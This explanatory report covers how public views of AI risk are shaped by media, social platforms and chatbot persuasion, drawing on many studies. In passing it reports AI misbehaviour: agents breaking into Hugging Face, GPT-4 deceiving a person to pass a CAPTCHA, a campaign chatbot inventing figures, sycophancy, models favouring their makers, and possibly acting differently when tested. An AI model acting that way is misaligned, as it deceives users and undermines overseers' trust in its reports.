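In the 1980s, risk researchers wanted to know why accidents that experts considered minor sometimes caused huge public reactions. No one was likely to die from the radiation released at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, but the accident led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. People took little interest in radon gas in their homes, though it was much more dangerous. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed one framework for both cases, in which media and social groups make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it.

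The process starts with a signal, which can be a personal experience or a piece of information. In July 2026, for example, the signal was the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Next, the signal passes through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, which include scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each station drops some of the information, stresses other parts and sends on a new message. A reporter might cut a technical report on the attack to 600 words, and a video creator might then pick out the most frightening sentence.

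People then interpret what reaches them. Kasperson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of meaning in a message, and a message about the attack could contain all of them:

- the fact that the agents entered another company's systems
- the inference that developers can't reliably contain their agents
- the value judgement that OpenAI should not have taken the risk
- a symbol, such as the killer machines of the *Terminator* films

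Adding or removing symbols may be the most powerful way to change a message. People check their interpretation of it with friends and colleagues before deciding whether to accept the danger or act against it.

Those actions have further consequences, such as new laws, lost sales, higher insurance costs and distrust of similar technologies. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, calls these ripple effects and notes that they can spread far beyond the original event. For instance, an attack by a few experimental agents could make hospitals hesitate to buy unrelated AI software.

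A signal can get stronger at one stage and weaken at another. The media amplified the calls for an AI slowdown in September 2026, but beliefs about AI's effect on society barely changed.

Research on risks other than AI supports the general idea. *Social amplification of risk*, a later analysis of 128 hazard events, concludes that social processes substantially shaped the events' effects on society and the economy. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which the perceived risk grew as people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain.

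The framework is harder to apply to existential risk. Three Mile Island looks like amplification because the public reacted far more strongly than the physical harm seemed to justify. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so there is no agreed estimate for judging whether society has exaggerated the danger or played it down. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, and described their proposal as a framework, not yet a theory.

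### Did South Korean readers follow the news?

*How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) used the framework to compare news about generative AI with readers' comments. The study covered 56,468 articles that appeared on Naver, South Korea's most popular news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. It also included up to ten comments from each article, those with the most likes minus dislikes, for a total of 68,393.

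Software then grouped article sentences and whole comments into topics. The largest news topics were about business, robots, semiconductor companies and shares. The largest comment topic, at 8.1% of the comments analysed, was short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall. Many of these comments concerned the semiconductor companies Samsung and Hynix. Readers were therefore partly following the news, but they talked about their own savings rather than the industry that reporters covered. They also raised subjects that were less prominent in the news, including video game regulation and cryptocurrency losses.

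To compare risks, Kim and Jung took definitions of 22 risks from earlier research and measured how closely the text in each topic matched them. They turned each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. For a risk definition *A* and a topic *B*, the cosine similarity is:

(*A* · *B*) ÷ (length of *A* × length of *B*)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The researchers treated scores of at least 0.5 as meaningful.

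| Rank | News articles | Readers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Job loss (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination, or false AI answers (0.508) | Leaks of sensitive data (0.482) |

Three of the five risks appear in both columns. Kim and Jung conclude that news coverage had only a limited effect on what readers discussed, and that readers stressed misuse and jobs while the media stressed cybersecurity.

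The scores are too rough to support much of that contrast. Only two of the comment scores reach Kim and Jung's threshold, and all five are very close together. The ranking also changes with the method. When they averaged each risk's scores across all topics, cybersecurity scored higher in the comments (0.360) than in the news (0.257), though both are below the threshold. A high score also shows only that a text resembles the definition of a risk, so a comment mocking people who worry about job loss could score as high as one expressing that worry.

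Comments seem to have partly followed the news. The match was loose even though comments appear under articles and should resemble the news more than conversations elsewhere do. The study can't show whether reading an article changed anyone's concerns.

It also contains little about extinction, which was not among the 22 risks. One commenter compared ChatGPT to *Terminator* and imagined machines keeping people as servants. The researchers list that comment as an example of the topic "cryptocurrencies and damages".

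### What do people discuss online?

On forums about AI's harms, many people write about their own lives. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 in two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. They used a language model to help give each post one main theme, but their table of themes covers 1,185 posts.

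Of those posts, 38.6% were about trouble controlling one's own use of chatbots, including addiction, relapse and recovery. Another 12.3% were about existential risk or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and 8.6% were about economic and social disruption. Posts about addiction expressed the most sadness and disgust, while fear was strongest in posts about losing control and about technical dangers.

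These percentages depend heavily on which forums were chosen. One of the two is for people who feel addicted to chatbots, so addiction was bound to rank high. Zhu and colleagues also caution that people with extreme experiences may be more likely to post. The study is more useful for showing how people talk about danger. One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk. Others retold a story in which GPT-4 pretended to have a disability to persuade a person to solve a website's test for humans, and they took it as proof that AI can persuade people to abandon safeguards. Users also told one another to read the comments to see what everyone else thought, which is the social checking that Kasperson and colleagues described.

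On other parts of social media, people talk about AI with much less fear. Zhou and colleagues analysed 21,773 articles, posts and videos about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was mostly positive and grew more positive over time. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive, and news was the least. TikTok and Reddit were less likely than news or press releases to mention risks. For example, only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts mentioned harm to the human side of health care, such as patients' relationships with the people who treat them.

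YouTube was much closer to the news. Problems with the quality of information, such as invented facts, came up in 76.1% of YouTube videos and 78.9% of news articles. Length probably explains part of the difference between platforms. The average YouTube video contained about 5,450 words and the average TikTok video 276, so YouTubers had far more time to discuss the risks.

People on TikTok and Reddit talked most about AI as a therapist or companion, while news coverage focused on diagnosis and other clinical uses. Someone who learned about AI in health from TikTok would therefore hear more about uses she might try herself and less about what could go wrong.

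Twitter seems to have been more concerned with AI's social effects than newspapers were. Anthis and colleagues compared 371,312 English-language newspaper articles with 1.39 million tweets posted by verified accounts up to April 2023. Newspapers gave relatively more space to the components of AI systems, such as smart home devices, while Twitter users gave more to issues such as European law. One Twitter topic was existential risk, with typical words such as "take over" and "wipe out". Verified users were an unusual minority, so the tweets are a better guide to what prominent people said than to what most users thought.

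In the same study, AI professionals who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either the technology's benefits or its dangers, and rarely both. The researchers suspect that warnings lose details as they spread. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict rules" may become "superintelligence is coming", which could excite investors instead of slowing anyone down. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

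### Does ranking favour alarm or hype?

Many platforms rank posts by engagement, the clicks, comments, shares and viewing time they expect each post to attract. This could favour alarming posts. In a hypothetical example, two creators make videos about the same new AI model, one frightening and one calm, and the platform shows each to 1,000 people. Sixty viewers leave a comment on the frightening video and 20 on the calm one. If the platform shows a video to 25 more people for every comment, the frightening video reaches another 1,500 people and the calm one another 500.

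The frightening video gets 1,000 × 0.06 × 25 = 1,500 new viewers in the next round, and the calm one gets 500. If viewers keep commenting at the same rates, the round after that brings 2,250 and 250. By then 4,750 people have seen the frightening video and 1,750 the calm one. Creators who notice this will make more frightening videos.

Frightening videos about AI can spread quickly even if the platform isn't designed to favor fear. A video about how AI will soon cure every disease would spread just as fast if it drew as many comments.

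The evidence doesn't settle whether alarm or hype does better. Kim and Jung cite a 2024 study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, which found that videos stressing the threat to society attracted more views and comments. But Zhou and colleagues found that videos about AI in health were mostly cheerful. Both could be right, since medicine is one of the areas where Americans are most hopeful about AI, and Zhou and colleagues counted what people posted while Schwarz looked at what people watched. Neither study isolates the effect of a platform's ranking, because frightening videos might attract more viewers even if the platform listed everything by date.

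Field experiments that change people's feeds can isolate the effect of how posts are ordered. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, showed a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but the researchers detected no change in political polarisation. In 2024, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X for about ten days. Showing people more or fewer posts that were hostile to the other party changed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

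Neither experiment was about AI risk. They suggest that reordering a whole feed may have little effect on attitudes in the short run, while changing how many posts of one kind people see can have a small effect. The effect could be larger for AI, because most people have firmer feelings about the opposing party than about AI. It could also be smaller, because posts about AI are only a small part of most people's feeds. To find out, researchers could use the same kind of browser extension to move posts about AI's dangers up some users' feeds and down others', then ask both groups about AI a month later.

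Even a good experiment of this sort would miss part of the effect. If creators already exaggerate because exaggerated videos rank higher, the comparison group sees exaggerated videos too.

### Why do feeds look more extreme than polls?

People who post often make up a larger share of a feed than they would of a poll, which counts each person once. Suppose a forum about AI has 1,000 members. Fifty are sure that AI will destroy humanity, fifty are sure that the danger is nonsense, and 900 are somewhere in between. Each of the hundred members with strong views posts 20 times a month, and the others each post once every two months.

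| Group | People | Posts a month | Share of people | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of catastrophe | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 41% |
| In between | 900 | 450 | 90% | 18% |
| Sure there is no danger | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 41% |

Half of Americans told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and they have little reason to post about it. A visitor to a forum would therefore think it had split into two camps, even if nine in ten members belonged to neither. If the posts with the strongest opinions also draw the most replies, ranking by engagement will make moderate views even harder to see.

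Real forums have many silent members too. The two Reddit communities that Zhu and colleagues studied had more than 26,500 members between them, about 11 for every post in the collection, so over 90% of members wrote none of those posts. Naver's readers also commented little. Kim and Jung collected up to ten comments per article but averaged 1.2, so most articles must have had far fewer than ten.

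People who read extreme posts about AI but don't post themselves may wrongly conclude that most people hold such views. Some of the posts may not represent a real person's opinion, since anyone can now use AI to write hundreds of them.

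## Can a conversation with a chatbot change someone's view of AI risk?

A conversation with a chatbot can probably change someone's view of AI risk, though most of the evidence comes from conversations about other subjects. In experiments, chatbots have weakened belief in conspiracy theories and changed people's views on political issues, sometimes more than skilled human persuaders could. Much of the effect on political views wears off within months.

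Unlike a news story or a video, a chatbot can reply to a user's own objection. If someone says AI can't be dangerous because people could always switch it off, the chatbot can respond to that point within seconds, and the user can then argue back.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an early experiment on whether a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A language model summarized the belief in a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it with evidence, and rated the statement again. Belief fell far more than it usually does when conspiracy theories are corrected, and the effect persisted for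 two months. This was surprising because many scholars had assumed that evidence could do little against such beliefs, on the grounds that people hold them for reasons other than accuracy, such as loyalty to a group.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. In one of their studies, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 among people who discussed their theory with the AI, but by only 1.4 points among people who chatted with it about an unrelated topic. Of those who at first thought their theory was probably true, 23% ended up thinking it was probably false, compared with 1.5% in the comparison group. Most people therefore still believed their theory afterwards, but less firmly. The chatbot also reduced belief among people whose friends and family mostly agreed with them.

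A chatbot could probably correct some mistaken beliefs about AI risk in the same way. Someone who thinks no serious scientist worries about extinction can learn who signed the 2023 statement, and someone who thinks all AI scientists expect extinction can learn that they disagree with each other about it. But no known fact settles whether people will lose control of future AI systems, so a chatbot can't refute a view on that question the way it can refute the claim that the Moon landings were faked.

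### Changing political views

Political issues resemble AI risk more closely, because there are often reasonable arguments on both sides. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about nine points on a 100-point scale. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

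The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, then worked with Oxford University and others to compare AI with human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited several kinds of persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, and the best persuaders won up to £1,000. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

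| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

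The AI beat every group, and the researchers found no good evidence that any individual did better than the AI's average. They also cite a 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues that found conversations with AI can shift voters' candidate preferences.

All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to convince. The researchers point out that AI may be no more persuasive than someone the listener knows and trusts, such as a friend.

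The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If views on AI risk behave like views on British policy, a single conversation would have little effect a year later.

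Other researchers have found chatbots less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans. In one, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. It was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students. In the other, chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

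The difference may come from how the chatbots argued. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to listen, build rapport and show compassion, and it typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation. The AI that beat the debaters had instructions to provide information, and it averaged 294 words per reply.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Facts seem to persuade people most. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only "Be as persuasive as you can". Two strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic instruction. These were appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a long, sympathetic style of conversation that campaigners use on doorsteps.

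Costello and colleagues tested the explanations by changing one feature of the conspiracy conversations at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| They told the chatbot to inform people rather than persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the chatbot to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
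| They warned participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so the other features may still contribute a little.

The evidence is less clear on how many facts a chatbot needs. Asking for short replies roughly halved the number of words in the conspiracy conversations without weakening the effect. But when researchers in the British study made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it became 4.2 points less persuasive, only matching the coached debaters. The British study shortened the AI's writing much more, to less than a fifth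 of its usual length, and delayed each reply by about a minute and a half. A conspiracy theory may also depend on a few claims that a chatbot can rebut quickly, whereas a political issue involves many separate considerations.

Under Zaller's model, the number of claims a chatbot makes could affect someone's view of AI risk. Anna, the bookkeeper from the earlier example, had four considerations in favour of AI and three against, averaging about +0.14. Suppose a chatbot gives her a dozen reasons to worry and she accepts five. Her average becomes (4 − 8)/12, or about −0.33. If it gives her only three reasons and she accepts one, her average is (4 − 4)/8, or zero. If she accepts five but can remember only one a month later, her average is also zero by then. These invented numbers show how a long list of arguments could have a large effect on the day and a small one later.

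Personalisation has mattered less than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about each participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their initial opinion. This made the models less than half a point more persuasive on average.

Answering an objection that someone has just typed is also a kind of tailoring, but its effect is harder to isolate because it happens in every conversation. In *Just the Facts*, a single message that responded to the participant's stated reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so the first reply may produce much of the effect. But the researchers did not compare that message with a general one about the same theory, so we don't know how much the tailoring contributed.

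The experiments give limited support to another possible explanation, that people believe chatbots because they seem neutral. In the conspiracy experiment, warning people that the chatbot wanted to change their minds made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was a human or an AI. People who trusted AI more changed their conspiracy beliefs more, but the conversations also worked on people with little trust in it.

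A different warning worked much better in conversations about politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's views by about half, though this was an average of only about two points on a 100-point scale. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

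These results may conflict less than they seem. A chatbot's facts can be right even if it is meant to persuade you, but you have reason to discount them if you learn it may have left out the other side. That reason is stronger in politics, where there is usually a good case on the other side. AI risk is more like politics in this respect, so a similar warning might work there too.

### Are the facts true?

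More persuasive chatbots are often less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 British experiments as accurate, but the figure varied widely. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

The false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. A model that produces more claims may start making false ones because it runs out of good ones.

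Listeners are poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a serious problem for conversations about AI risk, because few users could tell whether a chatbot had invented a survey of scientists or misdescribed a safety test. Such errors could leave them too worried about AI or not worried enough.

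### Questions about AI itself

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured how chatbots influence views on AI policy and tried to judge whether that influence is good. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which randomly chosen citizens answer questions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree and then answer again. People who disagree about which policy is right may still accept this as a fair way to change minds. If chatbots move opinion in the same direction as deliberation, that is some evidence that their influence is good.

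The experiment covered 65 proposals from earlier American deliberative polls, 34 of them about how chatbots should behave. One concerned whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations without telling them, and another whether a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to give answers that some people find offensive. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, either about one group of proposals or about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade.

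About 44% of those who discussed the chatbot proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting moves in either direction. Some of that movement is the usual instability of survey answers. But proposals that had gained support in the human deliberations also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, and people who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects.

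Deliberation had narrowed the spread of opinion, but the spread grew slightly after the chatbot conversations. That growth was not clearly larger than in the comparison group, so it is weak evidence that chatbots polarise people. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, may explain why opinions did not converge. In a deliberative poll, people also have to spend time with someone who disagrees with them.

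The experiment shows that ordinary conversations with chatbots can change what people want from AI. It was not designed to test beliefs about AI's dangers, and someone could change her mind about which sources a chatbot should cite without changing her view of the risk of human extinction from AI. The results matched those of human deliberation, but that doesn't prove people reached the right answers. The human discussions about chatbots involved 393 Americans in 2023, and the technology and the arguments have changed since then.

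Some evidence about extinction risk comes from a public event rather than a chatbot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. This suggests that hearing the case at length can change people's views substantially. But a starting median of 50% is very unusual, and people who choose to attend such an event may be especially open to its message.

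A chatbot might have a similar effect on people who are new to the subject. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot that argues that extinction is a serious risk, argues that it isn't, presents both cases, or discusses something else. The chatbot that presents both cases would be especially useful, because AI Impacts found that adding counterarguments more than cancelled the effect of its written arguments. They should also ask participants about salience.

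### Chatbots that argue for extinction risk

Some AI safety advocates have built chatbots to make their case. One of them asks for the user's age and profession, asks why they doubt that AI will kill everyone, and then tries to answer them. Its makers had noticed that people's questions show what information they lack, and wanted to automate the conversations they were already having with people such as taxi drivers and parliamentary staff. They considered about a third of the chatbot's answers "basically perfect".

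The chatbot's makers ask users to rate the conversation from 0 to 10, where 10 means that it completely changed their mind. High ratings are poor evidence that the chatbot works, though its makers take them as a sign that it does. Users choose whether to start a conversation and whether to rate it, and people who left annoyed after one answer may not have rated it. Some users gave a zero because they already agreed with the chatbot. Some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, which are also suspect because these researchers had presumably been convinced beforehand. Users who arrived through adverts gave a higher average rating than users overall, but the median was the same.

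Measuring a user's opinion before and after the conversation would be more informative than asking her how much it changed. One commenter suggested using the Existential Risk Observatory's before-and-after test, which would be an improvement but would still need a comparison group.

Other people who tried the chatbot raised several objections, including that it was too obviously trying to convince them and should first show interest in what they believed. The experiments suggest that this matters less than one might expect once a conversation has started, since framing the conversation as a debate did not weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs. But it could matter a great deal for whether people start a conversation.

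Another complaint was that the chatbot gave very long answers to short questions. Its makers agreed, but said they had not found a way to shorten the answers without weakening the arguments. Long answers full of facts may work well on people paid to read them but badly on someone using her phone on a bus.

One user told the chatbot that building advanced AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that people should stop building it. The chatbot kept trying to convince the user that all six were loaded. This was wasted effort for a campaign that wants people to support stopping, because the user already supported it.

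The most serious objection concerned accuracy. When a critic asked about experts' views, the chatbot gave a percentage and a quotation that did not appear in the paper it cited, along with broken links. The critic called it a "lying propaganda bot". Its makers replied that they had not programmed it to invent figures, that the page carried a warning about false links, and that the chatbot had said elsewhere that most machine learning researchers do not think extinction is more likely than not. They also said that nearly all conversations were about the arguments rather than surveys. Their reply answers the charge of deliberate lying, but a user who believed the false figure would still have been misled.

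Some commenters also worried that the same method could persuade people of anything, including that vaccines are dangerous. The makers thought their chatbot worked because its arguments were valid, but they kept its instructions private in case someone adapted them to argue for falsehoods. The 2026 British study supports the commenters' worry. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a chatbot's success in persuading people is not good evidence that it is right. Companies that want to play down AI risk could build a similar chatbot, and they could afford to advertise it far more widely.

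### Would people listen without being paid?

Participants in most of these experiments earned money for talking to the chatbot. Outside an experiment, an advocate has to get people's attention first. Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting attention when they estimated how much a campaign would spend to persuade one voter. They assumed that a chatbot conversation would have the same effect as in their experiment, a shift of five percentage points about a month later, and divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05. They compared the result with the cost of YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

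| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through adverts offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper because the comparison is uneven. Chen and colleagues reduced the adverts' effect to 1% of what they had found in the experiment, because real viewers pay less attention than paid participants, but they did not reduce the chatbots' effect. The 1% was also the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, whose median was 14%. With the median, an advert would shift opinion by 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter ($0.05 ÷ 0.007), far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers acknowledge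 that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect.

Their figures on attention are more reliable because they ran real adverts. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1 for talking to a chatbot, fewer than 1% sent it at least two messages. Advocates who want to change a whole country's views about extinction would have the same difficulty getting people to talk to a chatbot, even a very persuasive one.

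People may also be harder to persuade when they are encouraged to question what a chatbot tells them. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Early in each conversation, participants could choose ready-made replies that asked the chatbot for more detail or told it that it was wrong. Their confidence in their original arguments stayed fairly stable across the conversations. People who trusted language models more, and those who were more agreeable or outgoing, tended to report more change.

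The study's title is too strong, since a link between personality and change doesn't show that nobody else can be persuaded. The study also had no comparison group that discussed an unrelated subject. But its results are a good reason not to assume that ten conversations would have ten times the effect of one.

Attracting an audience is mainly a problem for chatbots built for a campaign. People already use general-purpose chatbots to write emails or plan holidays, and some of them will also ask about AI. They choose the question, can change the subject, and usually talk to a model that nobody has told to persuade them. The DeliberationBench conversations, which were the most like this, changed people's views, but by less than conversations in which a model was trying to persuade.

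## What happens when many people ask the same few chatbots about AI?

If the same chatbot slightly changes millions of people's views in the same direction, public opinion moves, even though one such change would make no difference. How far it moves depends on how many people ask chatbots about the news, how much they trust the answers, and whether different chatbots lean the same way.

### How many people get news from chatbots?

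About 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% called AI their main source of news. The figures come from the institute's annual Digital News Report (2026), which is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Use for news grew fastest in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that it was not rising in Britain and the United States.

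People who use chatbots for news tend to be young and interested in news. The share using them for news was 17% in the youngest age group, 5% in the oldest, and 18% among the heaviest news consumers. Heavy news consumers are also the most likely to act as opinion leaders, so they could pass a chatbot's answers on to friends who have never used one.

Many users want help interpreting the news. About 42% of them ask follow-up questions about a story, and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. Someone who reads that a scientist has warned of extinction might once have asked a colleague whether to take the warning seriously, and can now ask a chatbot.

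Fewer people use chatbots for politics. In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using them for information about that year's elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of those, 71% were checking things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to vote.

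Estimates of how much people trust chatbots vary widely. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trusted news from chatbots (44% of users and 17% of non-users). *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports much higher trust, based on a survey of 2,002 British adults in December 2025. In that survey, 63% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections, and 70% did for information about climate change. Respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, but less than experts and online search.

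The British figures are probably too high for the country as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. Regular users were much more likely than others to trust chatbots. "At least somewhat" is also a weak standard of trust, and only 16% trusted chatbots "very much" on elections. The survey asked about trust on six topics, none of which was AI. People might trust what a chatbot tells them about polling stations but doubt what it tells them about the company that made it.

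### Do chatbots favour their makers?

Someone who asks ChatGPT about the attack on Hugging Face is asking an OpenAI product about OpenAI's agents. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models discuss their own makers' troubles more favourably than those of other companies, using three models from each of seven companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

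Finke and Casper gathered bad news about these companies from *The New York Times* and Hacker News, a site where readers share and vote on links, covering April 2024 to April 2026. A language model scored the stories for controversy and possible damage to a company's reputation. After removing duplicates and adding some stories by hand, they had 206. One reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. Another was about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem.

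Each story went into 25 prompt templates. Some requested a summary or asked whether the story was accurate. Others asked whether the user should boycott the company, whether the company needed more regulation, or whether an employee should leave. Other language models then judged how favourable each answer was to the company, scoring the answer's language, content and completeness from 1 to 5. The final score was the average of these three scores.

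Raw scores alone would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are more favourable to every company. Suppose company A's model scores 3.5 on stories about A and 3.1 on stories about other companies, a gap of 0.4. If other companies' models score 3.2 and 3.0 on the same stories, their gap of 0.2 suggests that A's scandals are milder. The remaining 0.2 is favouritism by A's model.

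Finke and Casper made this adjustment for all the companies at once with a statistical model:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + template + *θ* × *χ* + error

Here *χ* is ½ when a model discusses its own maker and −½ when it discusses another company, so *θ* measures how much more favourable a model's answers are when they are about its own maker. They rescaled *θ* to run from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about every other company. The largest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 5 is four points, so multiplying *θ* by four converts it back into points.

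| Company | Favouritism (*θ*) | 95% confidence interval | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

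The results for the top four companies are very unlikely to be chance. If OpenAI's models were impartial, a result this strong would turn up less than once in 100,000 experiments. That probability does not measure the size of the effect, though. OpenAI's 0.14 is equivalent to making one answer in seven one point more favourable, and xAI's effect is about four times as big. Finke and Casper believe that all four effects are large enough to matter in practice, and point out that a model with an effect anywhere near 1 would be too biased to use. But they did not show the answers to any users, so nobody knows how much the favouritism changes people's opinions.

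For all four companies, the newest model showed the least favouritism, though for OpenAI the difference was negligible. Companies may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested and behave differently then. Two of Anthropic's models, and no others in the study, sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and that their answers deserved some scepticism. But Anthropic's models appeared to question whether a story was real in 22% of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of answers about other companies.

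The experiment can't show what causes the favouritism. A company might train its model to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training it on employees' writing. Finke and Casper also suggest that a model could develop the tendency on its own. They cite Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which include being cautious about harming the company's reputation, as possible evidence of intent. But that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted Claude to play down bad news.

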